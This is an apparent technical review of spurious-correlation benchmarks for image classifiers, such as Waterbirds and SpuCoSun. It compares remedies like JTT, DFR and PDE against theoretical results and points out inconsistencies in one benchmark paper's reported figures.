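In version 5, the list of big dog breeds includes the pug, the French bulldog and the affenpinscher, while the list of small breeds includes the Ibizan hound and the Norwegian elkhound. Size alone therefore does not define the dog classes, and a network has to learn some breeds individually. This probably lowers accuracy on the dog groups even for a network that ignores the background.

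The training set has 42,000 images, with 10,000 majority and 500 minority images in each class. The test set has 500 images per group. Joshi and colleagues write that the groups in the validation set are balanced, but their count by group is 500 images for each majority group and 25 for each minority group. The count is almost certainly right, because they write in their appendix that this validation set mirrors the training set, and they give the same ratio for both in the 2023 version.

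The difference matters because the validation set is used to choose the configuration. With 25 images in a group, one mistake changes the group's accuracy by four percentage points. If a network's true accuracy on that group is 65%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 9.5 points, which is larger than many of the differences between configurations.

### SpuCoSun

SpuCoSun reverses the roles of object and background in Waterbirds. The scene defines the class, and an object in front of it is the spurious feature. The scenes come from SUN397, a collection of photographs of places, and form four classes: recreational, residential, cultural and infrastructure.

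Joshi and colleagues make each picture by pasting an object onto a scene scaled to 224 × 224 pixels. They generate the object on a black background with a text-to-image model, cut it out with a segmentation program, and shrink it to fit within the central 112 × 112 pixels, a quarter of the picture's area.

Each class has a usual category of object, and there are two versions of the dataset:

| Class | Usual category | Fast-learned version | Slow-learned version |
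|---|---|---|---|
| Recreational | Sports equipment | Golf ball | Basketball, golf ball, tennis ball |
| Residential | Fruits and vegetables | Watermelon | Pumpkin, watermelon, broccoli |
| Cultural | Baked goods | Bagel | Muffin, bagel, pretzel |
| Infrastructure | Containers | Barrel | Waste container, can, barrel |

All four categories appear in every class, which gives 16 groups. In both versions, 98.5% of a class's training images show its usual category, and each of its three minority groups makes up 0.5%.

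A feature that looks nearly the same in every picture is easy to learn. In the fast-learned version, the network can recognize the category "sports equipment" from golf balls alone, while in the slow-learned version it must recognize three kinds of ball. Joshi and colleagues tracked the accuracy of the majority and minority groups during training and confirmed that the network learns the single object sooner. Even in the slow-learned version, the network learns the object before the scene.

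Corresponding pictures in the two versions differ only in the object, so the comparison is unusually well controlled. However, it does not completely isolate learning speed. A minority group that shows one object in the fast-learned version has the same number of pictures split among three objects in the other, so the network trains on each combination of scene and object less often.

The group sizes depend on the size of the training set, which Joshi and colleagues report inconsistently. Their description of the dataset gives 28,092 training examples *per class*, but their table of datasets lists 28,092 as the size of the whole training set. The total is more plausible, because the same table gives totals for every other dataset. Each class would then have 7,023 images, with about 6,918 in the majority group and 35 in each minority group. If 28,092 is instead the number per class, the minority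 groups are four times as large.

The descriptions of the other splits contain two smaller errors. Joshi and colleagues call the validation set of 1,612 images and the test set of 4,012 balanced, but neither can be divided evenly into 16 groups. The groups must have about 101 images in the validation set and 251 in the test set, with small differences that hardly matter. The table also gives a majority-to-minority ratio of 50:50 for the test set, but one majority and three minority groups of equal size would give 25:75.

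With these readings, the five datasets compare as follows:

| Dataset | Classes | Groups | Training | Validation | Test | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 4 | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 | 56 |
| CelebA | 2 | 4 | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 | 1,387 |
| UrbanCars | 2 | 8 | 7,989 | 999 | 1,000 | about 10 |
| SpuCoAnimals | 4 | 8 | 42,000 | 2,100 | 4,000 | 500 |
| SpuCoSun (each version) | 4 | 16 | 28,092 | 1,612 | 4,012 | about 35 |

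Pasting an object onto a scene hides part of the core feature. To measure how much this lowers accuracy, Joshi and colleagues trained one network with ERM on scenes with the central square masked out, and another on the original scenes with no object added. The lowest accuracy in any group was 71.3% for the first network and 82.8% for the second. They treat these figures as upper bounds on the accuracy the remedies can reach, and conclude that significant room for improvement remains.

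The room for improvement may be smaller than they suggest. The best remedies on the slow-learned version already reach between 67% and 70% worst-group accuracy, close to the masked result. A pasted ball or pretzel leaves the corners of the square visible, so the best accuracy this network can realistically reach is probably between the two figures.

The scenes without objects also show roughly how noisy a single group's accuracy is. Without objects, the four groups of a class should differ only by chance, yet in one class their accuracies range from 88.5% to 94.4%.

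### DFR, SSA and PDE

Joshi and colleagues compare ERM with eight remedies. Five of them, JTT, EIIL, SPARE, group balancing and GroupDRO, appeared above. The other three are DFR and SSA, which need group labels only on the validation set, and PDE, which needs them on the training set.

Kirichenko and colleagues proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR) in 2022. It is based on the idea that a network trained with ERM has learned the core feature as well as the spurious one, but gives the spurious one too much weight. DFR freezes every layer except the last, which combines the features into an output, and retrains that layer on a balanced part of the validation set. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) specifies that every group has the same number of images in this part.

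Suppose a network has one feature for the bird's shape and one for the background, each equal to +1 for "water" and −1 for "land", and ERM gives them weights of 1 and 3. A waterbird on land gets an output of 1 − 3 = −2, so the network classifies it as a landbird. In the balanced data, the background no longer predicts the class, so retraining on that data moves the background's weight towards zero and the output for this bird becomes positive.

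The balanced set can be very small. On SpuCoAnimals, each minority group has only 25 validation images, so the balanced set has at most 8 × 25 = 200 images. A last layer with many weights could easily overfit so few examples. DFR therefore adds an ℓ1 penalty, which pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero, and averages the last layers trained on several random balanced samples.

*Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022), or SSA, uses the labelled validation images to guess the groups of the training images. It trains a network $\hat p$ that outputs a probability for each group, by minimizing

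$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(\hat p(\cdot\mid x),g)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}\big[\mathbf 1\{\max_{g'}\hat p(g'\mid x)\ge\tau\}\;\mathrm{CE}(\hat p(\cdot\mid x),\hat g)\big].$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy loss, $g$ is the known group of a validation image, and $\hat g$ is the most probable group of a training image according to the network. The first term fits the known labels. The second term uses $\hat g$ as the label when its probability is at least $\tau$. With $\tau=0.9$, the second term includes a training image that the network assigns to "landbirds on water" with a probability of 95%, but leaves out one with a probability of 60%.

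SSA divides the training set into several parts and trains a separate predictor for each part, using only the other parts as unlabelled data. Each predictor therefore infers groups only for images it has not trained on, which presumably keeps it from merely repeating its earlier predictions. GroupDRO then uses the inferred groups.

SpuCo's implementation of SSA may be weaker than the original. On Waterbirds it reached 85.1% worst-group accuracy, compared with 89.0% in the original publication. Joshi and colleagues contacted the developers of SSA but could not resolve the difference.

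In *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023) analyse a small nonlinear network and find that spurious features come to dominate it when the groups are imbalanced and those features are easy to learn. Their remedy, progressive data expansion (PDE), starts with a warm-up stage that trains the network on a small subset with the same number of images from every group. PDE then adds small random batches of the remaining training images at regular intervals. They hope that the network, having started to learn the core feature, will continue to do so.

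With the best-performing settings on SpuCoAnimals, PDE trains for 100 epochs. The first 20 are warm-up, after which it adds 10 images every two epochs, or about 400 in all. If the warm-up subset contains 500 images from each of the eight groups, the network trains on only about 4,400 of the 42,000 training images. All the added images come from majority groups, because the warm-up subset already includes all the minority ones. This makes PDE similar to the crude balancing of Idrissi and colleagues, who discarded images until all groups were the same size. Deng and colleagues report training up to ten times faster than earlier methods, and the small amount of data may be part of the reason.

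### Choosing configurations and backbones

For each method and dataset, Joshi and colleagues draw 16 random configurations from a grid of hyperparameters and train a network with each. They rank the configurations by worst-group accuracy on the validation set and retrain the top three with three random seeds each, which fix the random choices in training, such as the order of the images. They average each configuration's results over its three seeds and report the best average with its standard deviation. The search follows two earlier benchmarks, DomainBed and SubpopBench.

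Joshi and colleagues do not state whether they chose the best of the three averages by validation or test accuracy. If they used test accuracy, the published scores are slightly too high.

Sixteen draws also mean very different things for different methods. These are the numbers of combinations in the ranges that version 5 lists for SpuCoAnimals:

| Method | Combinations | Largest share that 16 draws can cover |
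|---|---|---|
| ERM, group balancing, GroupDRO | 9 each | 100% |
| DFR | 24 | 67% |
| JTT, PDE | 48 each | 33% |
| EIIL, SPARE | 128 each | 12.5% |
| SSA | 576 | 2.8% |

ERM, group balancing and GroupDRO have fewer than 16 different configurations, so the stated procedure cannot have applied to them as written. For EIIL, the best configuration on SpuCoAnimals uses a weight decay of 0.00001 in the GroupDRO stage. The listed range contains only 0.1 and 1, so either the list is incomplete or the search went beyond it.

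The procedure may not apply to Waterbirds. For ERM and the seven remedies that appear in both versions, the Waterbirds scores and error bars in version 5 are identical to those in the 2023 version, so Joshi and colleagues evidently carried them over. Group balancing also has the same worst-group accuracy (69.9%) and average accuracy (79.1%) on SpuCoAnimals as on SpuCoSun, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

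The count of 5,000 models is also hard to reconstruct. Nine methods on six datasets (counting the two versions of SpuCoSun separately), with 16 + 9 = 25 runs for each combination, come to 1,350 runs. Group inference requires at least two networks per run, which raises the count but not to 5,000. The rest presumably comes from wider searches and additional experiments.

The *backbone*, the pretrained network that training starts from, differs between the old and the new datasets. For Waterbirds, CelebA and UrbanCars, Joshi and colleagues use a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, as earlier studies did. For SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun, they use a ResNet50 from CLIP and train only its final projection layer. One reason for the change is that SpuCoAnimals consists of ImageNet pictures, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may already have been trained on them.

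This choice brings back the problem that the 2023 version criticized. There, Joshi and colleagues trained a smaller network, a ResNet18, on SpuCoAnimals from random initialization, so that a good score would show that the method had helped the network learn the core feature. With all layers but the last frozen, a method can only change how the network combines features that CLIP has already learned. Every method then works somewhat like DFR, and a "slow-learned" feature is one that the last layer is slow to use.

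The scores depend heavily on the backbone. ERM's worst-group accuracy on SpuCoAnimals was 9.5% with the ResNet18 and 39.0% with the CLIP network. Joshi and colleagues also tried a CLIP vision transformer, which has a different architecture, on the slow-learned version of SpuCoSun, and PDE's worst-group accuracy rose from 67.6% to 89.2%. In version 5, all the two-class datasets use the ImageNet backbone and all the four-class datasets use CLIP, so any comparison between two and four classes also compares the two backbones.

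## When the spurious feature is learned late

JTT, EIIL and SPARE all depend on a point in training when the reference model uses almost nothing but the spurious feature, so that its outputs separate the groups. Earlier in training, its errors are spread over all groups. Later, it classifies minority images correctly too, because it has learned the core feature or memorized the images. If the network takes longer to learn the spurious feature, it learns parts of the core feature in the meantime, and there may be no point at which its outputs separate the groups.

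The invented class of 950 majority and 50 minority images illustrates the problem. In the earlier example, the reference model misclassified 60 majority and 40 minority images. Suppose instead that it has half learned both features. It now misclassifies 100 majority images, because neither feature is reliable yet, but only 15 minority images, because it has learned enough of the core feature to classify the other 35 correctly. The error set has 115 images, with a precision of 13% and a recall of 30%. Upsampling it 20 times gives an epoch of 3,185 images, with 2,300 from the error set and 885 others. Minority images make up 335 of these, or 10.5%, compared with 28% in the earlier example. A larger upsampling factor would hardly help, because the minority share cannot exceed 13%. The 35 minority images outside the error set fall from 3.5% of the data to 1.1%.

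A spurious feature that varies from picture to picture can cause this, and the formula that Yang and colleagues derived for the first training steps shows why. In the example with two such classes, the core feature contributed 0.50 to the output and the spurious feature 0.45. Now replace the single spurious feature with three unrelated ones of the same strength, each present in a third of the images. The formula counts how many images show a feature, so each of the three contributes only 0.15. The theory also allows for noise in the outputs. With an assumed standard deviation of 0.2, the figures are:

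| | One spurious feature | Three variants |
|---|---|---|
| Mean output, majority images | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Mean output, minority images | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Minority images misclassified (output below 0) | 40% | 4% |
| Recall of a cut at 0.50 | 99% | 77% |
| Precision of a cut at 0.50 | 81% | 15% |

An error set would miss nearly every minority image in the second case. A method that splits the outputs into two clusters would still find most of them, but mixed with a much larger number of majority images. The three kinds of ball in SpuCoSun are related because they are all round, so the real effect should be smaller than in this calculation.

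### Slow and fast objects in SpuCoSun

Joshi and colleagues trained ERM and all eight remedies on both versions of SpuCoSun, whose pictures differ only in the pasted object. These are the worst-group accuracies, with standard deviations over three seeds:

| Method | Slow-learned | Fast-learned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 29.3 ± 1.4 | 21.9 ± 3.5 | +7.4 |
| JTT | 55.8 ± 1.1 | 63.5 ± 0.3 | −7.7 |
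| SPARE | 62.2 ± 1.4 | 66.3 ± 1.6 | −4.1 |
| EIIL | 65.9 ± 1.3 | 64.4 ± 3.2 | +1.5 |
| SSA | 68.7 ± 0.8 | 66.0 ± 0.6 | +2.7 |
| DFR | 67.3 ± 1.6 | 68.2 ± 0.7 | −0.9 |
| Group balancing | 69.9 ± 0.6 | 64.4 ± 1.5 | +5.5 |
| GroupDRO | 65.5 ± 2.3 | 64.7 ± 1.8 | +0.8 |
| PDE | 67.6 ± 0.8 | 66.0 ± 2.7 | +1.6 |

ERM scores higher on the slow-learned version than on the fast-learned one, and all three methods that train with true group labels also score at least slightly higher. JTT and SPARE score lower on the slow-learned version, but SSA and DFR do not; they use labelled validation images and so do not depend on an early snapshot of a reference model. On the fast-learned version, the three group inference methods average 64.7% and the three methods with true labels average 65.0%. On the slow-learned version, the averages are 61.3% and 67.7%, so the gap grows from 0.3 to 6.4 points.

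JTT's average accuracy also supports this. It is 88.8% on the slow-learned version and 85.1% on the fast-learned one, while ERM scores about 96% on both. With higher average and lower worst-group accuracy on the slow-learned version, JTT is closer to ERM there, as expected if JTT's upsampled data still consisted mostly of majority images.

Joshi and colleagues also measured the share of minority images that each method wrongly marks as majority, which they describe as large when the network learns the spurious feature slowly. They say this happens because the reference model already relies partly on the core feature early in training. This share is one minus the recall, so it does not show how many majority images the methods wrongly mark as minority. In the three-variant calculation above, clustering loses far more precision than recall.

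Each group has about 251 test images, so an accuracy near 65% has a standard error of about three points, and small differences may be noise. The standard deviations in the table do not include this error, because all three seeds use the same test images. Some of the error cancels when the two versions are compared, since they use the same scenes. JTT's loss of 7.7 points is too large for this error to explain, but SPARE's loss of 4.1 points is less certain.

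### EIIL and the choice of epoch

EIIL does not fit the general claim that late learning defeats group inference. Its worst-group accuracy is 65.9% on the slow-learned version and 64.4% on the fast-learned one, a difference well within the error bars. On the slow-learned version, EIIL is only 1.7 points behind PDE, which uses true labels, although Joshi and colleagues write that it falls far behind such methods. The fairest comparison is with GroupDRO on the true groups, because EIIL passes its inferred groups to GroupDRO. GroupDRO's scores are practically the same as EIIL's, at 65.5% on the slow-learned version and 64.7% on the fast-learned one.

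The gap looks larger when group balancing is the standard. Its 69.9% on the slow-learned version is four points above EIIL and 14 above JTT, but that figure may be a copying error. Against PDE's 67.6%, JTT is still 11.8 points behind and SPARE is 5.4 behind. The finding therefore holds for JTT and probably for SPARE, but not for EIIL.

The reference models may also have been stopped at the wrong time. If the network learns the spurious feature later, the obvious response is to infer the groups later. But the search ranges that Joshi and colleagues list for their new datasets include only epochs 1 and 2. All their best settings for SpuCoSun are within this range, whereas JTT's best setting on Waterbirds was epoch 60. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether inferring the groups at a later epoch would have worked.

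For JTT and SPARE, the best setting was epoch 1 on the slow-learned version and epoch 2 on the fast-learned one, the opposite of the expected order if a slow-learned feature only needed more time. For EIIL, the best setting was epoch 2 on the slow-learned version and epoch 1 on the fast-learned one. With only two candidate epochs and 16 random configurations, these differences could easily be due to chance.

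A rough calculation suggests that inferring the groups later in training would have been worth trying. After 40 epochs of ERM on the slow-learned version, the network scores 96.0% on average and 29.3% on its worst group. The calculation assumes that all minority groups are as hard as the worst one and that the network makes errors at the same rates on training images as on test images, which is plausible because only its final projection layer was trained. In a class of about 6,918 majority and 105 minority images, the network would then misclassify about 206 majority and 74 minority images, so its error set would identify minority images with 71% recall and 26% precision. Both figures would be lower if the other minority groups were easier. Even so, the finished network evidently relies heavily on the pasted object, and its errors might reveal the groups better than those of a network trained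 for one epoch.

### Results with a vision transformer

The pattern also changes with the backbone. Joshi and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with a CLIP vision transformer:

| Method | Worst group, slow | Worst group, fast | Average, slow | Average, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.8 | 38.6 | 97.9 | 97.8 |
| SPARE | 86.1 | 84.7 | 95.5 | 97.2 |
| EIIL | 83.1 | 86.7 | 90.9 | 94.7 |
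| DFR | 87.9 | 89.2 | 94.3 | 92.9 |
| Group balancing | 77.7 | 78.9 | 90.6 | 90.5 |
| PDE | 89.2 | 87.5 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

SPARE and EIIL each do worse on the slow-learned version with only one of the two backbones. SPARE loses 4.1 points with the ResNet50 but gains 1.4 with the other backbone, while EIIL gains 1.5 points with the ResNet50 but loses 3.6 with the other. JTT had the largest loss with the ResNet50, but the comparison on the other backbone leaves it out, so these results don't show whether it would do worse there too.

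A possible explanation is that the vision transformer's features already place basketballs, golf balls and tennis balls close together. The last layer could then learn the category "sports equipment" almost as quickly from three objects as from one. Whether a spurious feature is learned slowly depends on the network as well as on the pictures. But ERM's worst-group accuracy still differs by 9.2 points between the two versions, slightly more than with the ResNet50, so the objects still make a difference.

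SPARE also beats group balancing with true labels, by 8.4 points on the slow-learned version and 5.8 on the fast-learned one. But group balancing probably ran with poor settings, since its average accuracy is also lower and it is more than eight points behind PDE, which uses the same labels. SPARE's lead is therefore not good evidence that guessed groups are better than true ones. SPARE is about three points behind PDE on both versions, so late learning does not measurably hurt it with this backbone.

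### When the network learns the spurious feature first

Several theoretical studies ask under what conditions the moment that group inference needs exists. The simplest answer is a condition on the strength of the two features. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, consider two classes in which a share $\rho$ of the images belongs to the majority. They assume that

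$$\beta_s\,(2\rho-1)>\beta_c,$$

where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features. The factor $2\rho-1$ is the majority share minus the minority share, because minority images pull the network away from the spurious feature. Li and colleagues reached the same condition for NSF by a different route, with the square of their feature strength $B$ in place of $\beta_s$, so at a majority share of 95%, $\beta_s$ again has to exceed $\beta_c$ by at least 11%.

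Fazla and Hashemi prove that, under this condition, there is a period at the start of training when the expected output has the correct sign for every majority image and the wrong sign for every minority image. The loss is then below $\log 2$ for the majority and above it for the minority, where $\log 2$ is the loss of a network that gives both classes a probability of 50%. Apart from random variation between training runs, an error set collected in this period would therefore contain exactly the minority images.

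The proof applies to very wide networks, whose training is almost linear, and to a simplified model of the data in which the core and spurious parts are cleanly separate. It shows that the period exists but not how long it lasts. Fazla and Hashemi also deliberately leave the two strengths without a strict definition, so a researcher cannot use the condition to predict whether group inference will work on a new dataset. To check the order of learning on Waterbirds, they cut the landbirds out of their land backgrounds and gave a trained network the bird and the background separately. The outputs for the backgrounds settled much faster during training than those for the birds.

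The method tries to strengthen the early preference for the spurious feature. After each epoch, the first network gives every image a weight of $\exp(-\ell/m)$, where $\ell$ is the image's loss and $m$ the median loss. An image with half the median loss gets a weight of 0.61, and one with three times the median loss gets 0.05. If the easy images are easy because of the spurious feature, the network becomes increasingly biased towards it, and the groups become easier to separate. If the network already relies partly on the core feature, the same weights could strengthen that reliance too. The method therefore still depends on the order in which the network learns the features.

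*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes how long the early period lasts. Its inputs are lists of $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1. The class depends on whether the first two numbers are equal, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the class alone, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the spurious feature and agrees with the class in most examples. The network has two layers, both trained with the usual small batches.

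The weights on both features grow geometrically at first, at comparable rates. But the spurious feature has a head start of roughly $\sqrt d$, apart from logarithmic factors, which is a factor of 10 when $d = 100$ and 100 when $d = 10{,}000$. Soon the network's predictions depend only on the spurious feature. The network then classifies the majority examples so confidently that they contribute little to further updates, and the core feature nearly stops growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even with enough data to learn the XOR rule if there were no spurious feature.

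This result requires the minority share to shrink towards zero faster than $1/\log d$, but real benchmarks have a fixed minority share. In simulations with a large enough fixed share, the weight on the spurious feature rose and then fell, and some neurons learned the XOR rule after about 500 updates. The analysis of the first phase, in which the spurious feature takes over, still holds for a fixed share.

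For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar also study a single idealized neuron that has already learned the spurious feature. The core feature then grows at the rate

$$R=2\rho(1-\rho)\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

$R$ is 0.28 with a minority of 5% and 0.12 with a minority of 1.5%, as in each class of SpuCoSun. If the weight on the core feature starts at 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.05, the core feature overtakes the spurious one after about 370 updates with the larger minority and 860 with the smaller one. A smaller minority leaves more time for inferring groups. These numbers only illustrate the trend, because the formula leaves out the core feature's effect on the neuron's outputs and all interactions between neurons.

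Both theories describe cases in which the network learns the spurious feature early. In the XOR model, this feature is a single number, which is about as simple as a feature can be. The theories therefore explain why early inference works on datasets such as Waterbirds, but they do not guarantee that it works when the spurious feature is nearly as complicated as the core feature.

### A counterexample to learning in two phases

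In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) varied the complexity of both features directly. Their inputs are also lists of 1 and −1. One set of positions determines the core feature, another determines the spurious feature, and the rest are noise. The two features agree in a fraction $\rho$ of the examples. Because the features are mathematical functions, the experimenters can make either one more complex without changing anything else.

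They used two kinds of function. A *parity* is the product of $k$ numbers. Flipping any one of them flips the result, so a network that has found only some of the right positions gains nothing. A *staircase* is the sign of a sum such as

$$x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+\dots+x_1x_2\cdots x_k.$$

On a staircase, the network can start with $x_1$, which partly predicts the result, and then add $x_1x_2$ and the longer terms one by one. Learning time grows polynomially with $k$ for a staircase but exponentially for a parity.

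With parities, the two features separate clearly. Let $k_s$ and $k_c$ be the number of positions in the spurious and core parities. From the initial gradients that Qiu and colleagues derive, the pull towards the spurious feature exceeds the pull towards the core feature by a factor of roughly

$$(2\rho-1)\,d^{(k_c-k_s)/2},$$

apart from constants. With $d=50$, $\rho=0.9$, $k_s=4$ and $k_c=6$, this factor is about 40. If both parities have the same number of positions, it is 0.8, and the core feature has the stronger pull.

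Once the network has learned the spurious feature, it learns the core feature at only $4\rho(1-\rho)$ times the normal speed, where $\rho$ is the majority share. This is 36% of normal speed when the share is 90% and 19% when it is 95%. A spurious feature that is learned quickly therefore prolongs the period that group inference needs. While the network is still learning a complicated spurious feature, it can learn the core feature at closer to full speed. The derivation assumes that one part of the network has learned the spurious feature perfectly and that the rest still outputs almost nothing.

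In the parity experiments, the spurious feature used 4 positions and the core feature 10. The network's reliance on the spurious feature rose sharply early in training, and both JTT and SPARE could identify the minority examples. In the staircase experiments, the features used 7 and 14 positions. The network learned the lower steps of both staircases at the same time, so it never used the spurious feature alone.

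Qiu and colleagues measured the quality of the inferred minority with the Jaccard score, which divides the number of examples in both the inferred and the true minority by the number in either. In the invented class, an error set with 60 majority and 40 minority images scores 40/110 = 0.36, and one with 100 majority and 15 minority images scores 15/150 = 0.10. On the staircase data, neither JTT nor SPARE reached 0.5 at any point in training. Neither did on a dataset they built by joining two unrelated pictures into each image, one for each feature, with harder features than such datasets usually have.

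A method can work even when its score is below 0.5. JTT raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 14 points, although its error set there has a Jaccard score of only about 0.32, calculated from Liu and colleagues' counts. In the staircase and joined-image experiments, upsampling the inferred minority did not improve worst-group accuracy, which is stronger evidence of failure than a low score.

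This is the strongest evidence that early inference can fail whichever epoch is chosen, because the score stayed low throughout training. It comes mostly from small networks on artificial data, and the proofs cover only parities. LaBonte and Muthukumar agree that learning need not happen in separate phases. In their model, the two features mix in a very short initial stage and again later in training when the minority share is fixed.

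SpuCoSun may be a milder case than the staircases. The mostly frozen CLIP network cannot build new features step by step, so a condition on feature strength probably describes its behaviour better than the complexity of parities and staircases. This condition would also fit the vision transformer results, since a different backbone gives the same objects and scenes different strengths.

### Inferring groups after convergence

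*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) avoids the early period by training the reference model with ERM until it fits the training set, when neither its errors nor its losses distinguish the groups. The idea is that the network still classifies majority and minority images differently. It handles majority images with a shared rule, such as "water means waterbird", but has to memorize minority images one at a time. A small change to the image should be more likely to overturn a memorized answer.

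The test classifies each training image and a blurred copy of it, and flags the image as minority if the two predicted classes differ. For Waterbirds, Kumar uses a Gaussian blur with a kernel of 21 pixels, about a tenth of the image's width, which removes fine detail but keeps colours and coarse shapes. Each class then has a flagged and an unflagged group, and a second network trains on batches in which all four groups appear equally often. The method needs no stopping epoch or threshold because it only checks whether the predicted class changes.

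The share of flagged images and the test accuracies by group were:

| Group | Training images | Flagged | ERM | Inferred groups | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% | 99.7 | 97.8 | 96.8 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% | 77.8 | 81.0 | 89.7 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% | 57.3 | 80.8 | 85.8 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% | 93.6 | 93.5 | 91.9 |

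Worst-group accuracy rises from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for balancing with the true groups. The test flags 462 images, of which 169 belong to a minority group, so its precision is 36.6%. Its recall is 70.4%. Its Jaccard score is 0.32, about the same as for JTT's error set.

Kumar argues that the low precision matters little, because giving extra weight to a majority image does less harm than missing a minority one. The results for landbirds on water cast doubt on this. Only about a third of the flagged landbirds are on water, so after rebalancing, landbirds on water make up about 18% of all landbirds drawn instead of half. Their accuracy rises by 3.2 points, compared with 11.9 points when the true groups are used. About half of the flagged waterbirds are on land, and accuracy for waterbirds on land rises by 23.5 points, compared with 28.5 with the true groups.

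Part of that larger gain may come from balancing the classes rather than from finding the minority. Rebalancing also raises the share of waterbirds in the batches from 23% to 50%, which should by itself help the network recognize them. Kumar does not report a run that balances only the classes, so the two effects cannot be separated. The gain also starts from a low baseline, since Joshi and colleagues measured 80.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for a carefully tuned ERM network, almost as high as this method reaches.

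Kumar tested the method only on Waterbirds, with a single seed, and did not compare it with published group inference methods under the same conditions. It has therefore not been tried on a spurious feature that the network learns late. In principle it should suit such a feature, because it does not matter when the network learned the shared rule as long as the finished network uses it. However, the user must choose a blur size instead of a stopping epoch, and Kumar tried only one size in these experiments.

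SpuCoSun would be a demanding test for two reasons. First, a CLIP network with frozen layers may be unable to memorize the minority images, which would leave no fragile answers to detect. Second, blurring a Waterbirds image removes details of the bird but preserves the spurious feature, a broad background. In SpuCoSun, the spurious feature is the object in the middle, which blurring might damage more than the scene. Predictions for majority images could then change more often than those for minority images, and the method would flag the wrong group.

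## More groups and more classes

Joshi and colleagues study the effect of the number of groups and classes by comparing scores across datasets, because the two versions of SpuCoSun have the same groups and classes. Waterbirds and CelebA have two classes and four groups, UrbanCars has two classes and eight groups, SpuCoAnimals has four classes and eight groups, and SpuCoSun has four classes and 16 groups. They conclude that accuracy disparity grows almost linearly with the number of groups, and that more classes make it harder to raise worst-group accuracy without losing average accuracy.

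These are their main results, with worst-group accuracy before the slash and average accuracy after it. SpuCoSun here is the slow-learned version.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | SpuCoAnimals | SpuCoSun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.1 / 97.8 | 78.7 / 83.4 | 56.8 / 96.4 | 39.0 / 75.8 | 29.3 / 96.0 |
| JTT | 83.1 / 90.6 | 81.5 / 88.1 | 68.3 / 91.9 | 57.4 / 83.6 | 55.8 / 88.8 |
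| SPARE | 91.6 / 96.2 | 86.5 / 89.8 | 80.5 / 90.3 | 61.6 / 76.5 | 62.2 / 80.3 |
| EIIL | 83.5 / 94.2 | 78.9 / 86.9 | 78.9 / 90.2 | 64.9 / 77.3 | 65.9 / 76.1 |
| SSA | 85.1 / 96.7 | 89.4 / 91.2 | 78.7 / 93.4 | 64.4 / 75.5 | 68.7 / 83.9 |
| DFR | 90.6 / 93.4 | 89.1 / 91.3 | 81.9 / 92.5 | 66.5 / 80.0 | 67.3 / 79.9 |
| Group balancing | 88.1 / 95.5 | 88.6 / 91.1 | 82.7 / 92.8 | 69.9 / 79.1 | 69.9 / 79.1 |
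| GroupDRO | 85.7 / 94.3 | 89.4 / 91.4 | 78.9 / 92.7 | 67.1 / 75.1 | 65.5 / 78.2 |
| PDE | 90.3 / 92.4 | 91.0 / 92.0 | 84.3 / 92.2 | 70.1 / 78.7 | 67.6 / 77.7 |

The standard deviations over three seeds are mostly below three points. The largest is 6.7 points, for JTT's worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars.

### Disparity with four, eight and 16 groups

Joshi and colleagues write that the disparity, averaged over the methods, is at most 5 points with four groups, nearly 10 with eight and as high as 18 with 16. Their own table gives different averages:

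| Average disparity | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | SpuCoAnimals | SpuCoSun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight remedies | 6.9 | 3.4 | 12.7 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Group inference (JTT, SPARE, EIIL) | 7.6 | 6.0 | 14.9 | 17.8 | 20.4 |
| Validation labels (SSA, DFR) | 7.2 | 2.0 | 12.7 | 12.3 | 13.9 |
| Training labels (group balancing, GroupDRO, PDE) | 6.0 | 1.8 | 10.6 | 8.6 | 10.7 |
| ERM alone | 17.7 | 4.7 | 39.6 | 36.8 | 66.7 |

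Adding ERM to the eight remedies does not reproduce the published figures either. The averages would then be 8.1, 3.6, 15.7, 15.6 and 20.9.

The difference matters for the claim that disparity grows linearly with the number of groups. The figures of 5, 10 and 18 lie close to a straight line that rises by about one point per additional group. In the recomputed averages, disparity rises from 5.2 points with four groups to 12.9 with eight, or 1.9 points per additional group. From eight to 16 groups it rises by 2.3 points, or 0.3 per additional group. The disparities on Waterbirds and CelebA differ by more than 2.3 points, although both datasets have four groups.

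Most of the remaining increase comes from group inference, especially JTT, whose disparity on SpuCoSun is 33 points. Without JTT, the averages are 11.2 on UrbanCars, 11.1 on SpuCoAnimals and 12.6 on SpuCoSun. Among the methods with true training labels, disparity is nearly the same on SpuCoSun as on UrbanCars, which has half as many groups. Group balancing's identical scores on SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun may be a copying error, but leaving the method out changes these averages by less than one point.

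ERM's disparity, by contrast, grows steeply, to 66.7 points on SpuCoSun. The remedies remove 77% of that disparity, compared with about two thirds on the eight-group datasets and 61% on Waterbirds. Part of this reduction comes from lowering average accuracy, from 96.0% with ERM to 80.5% with the typical remedy.

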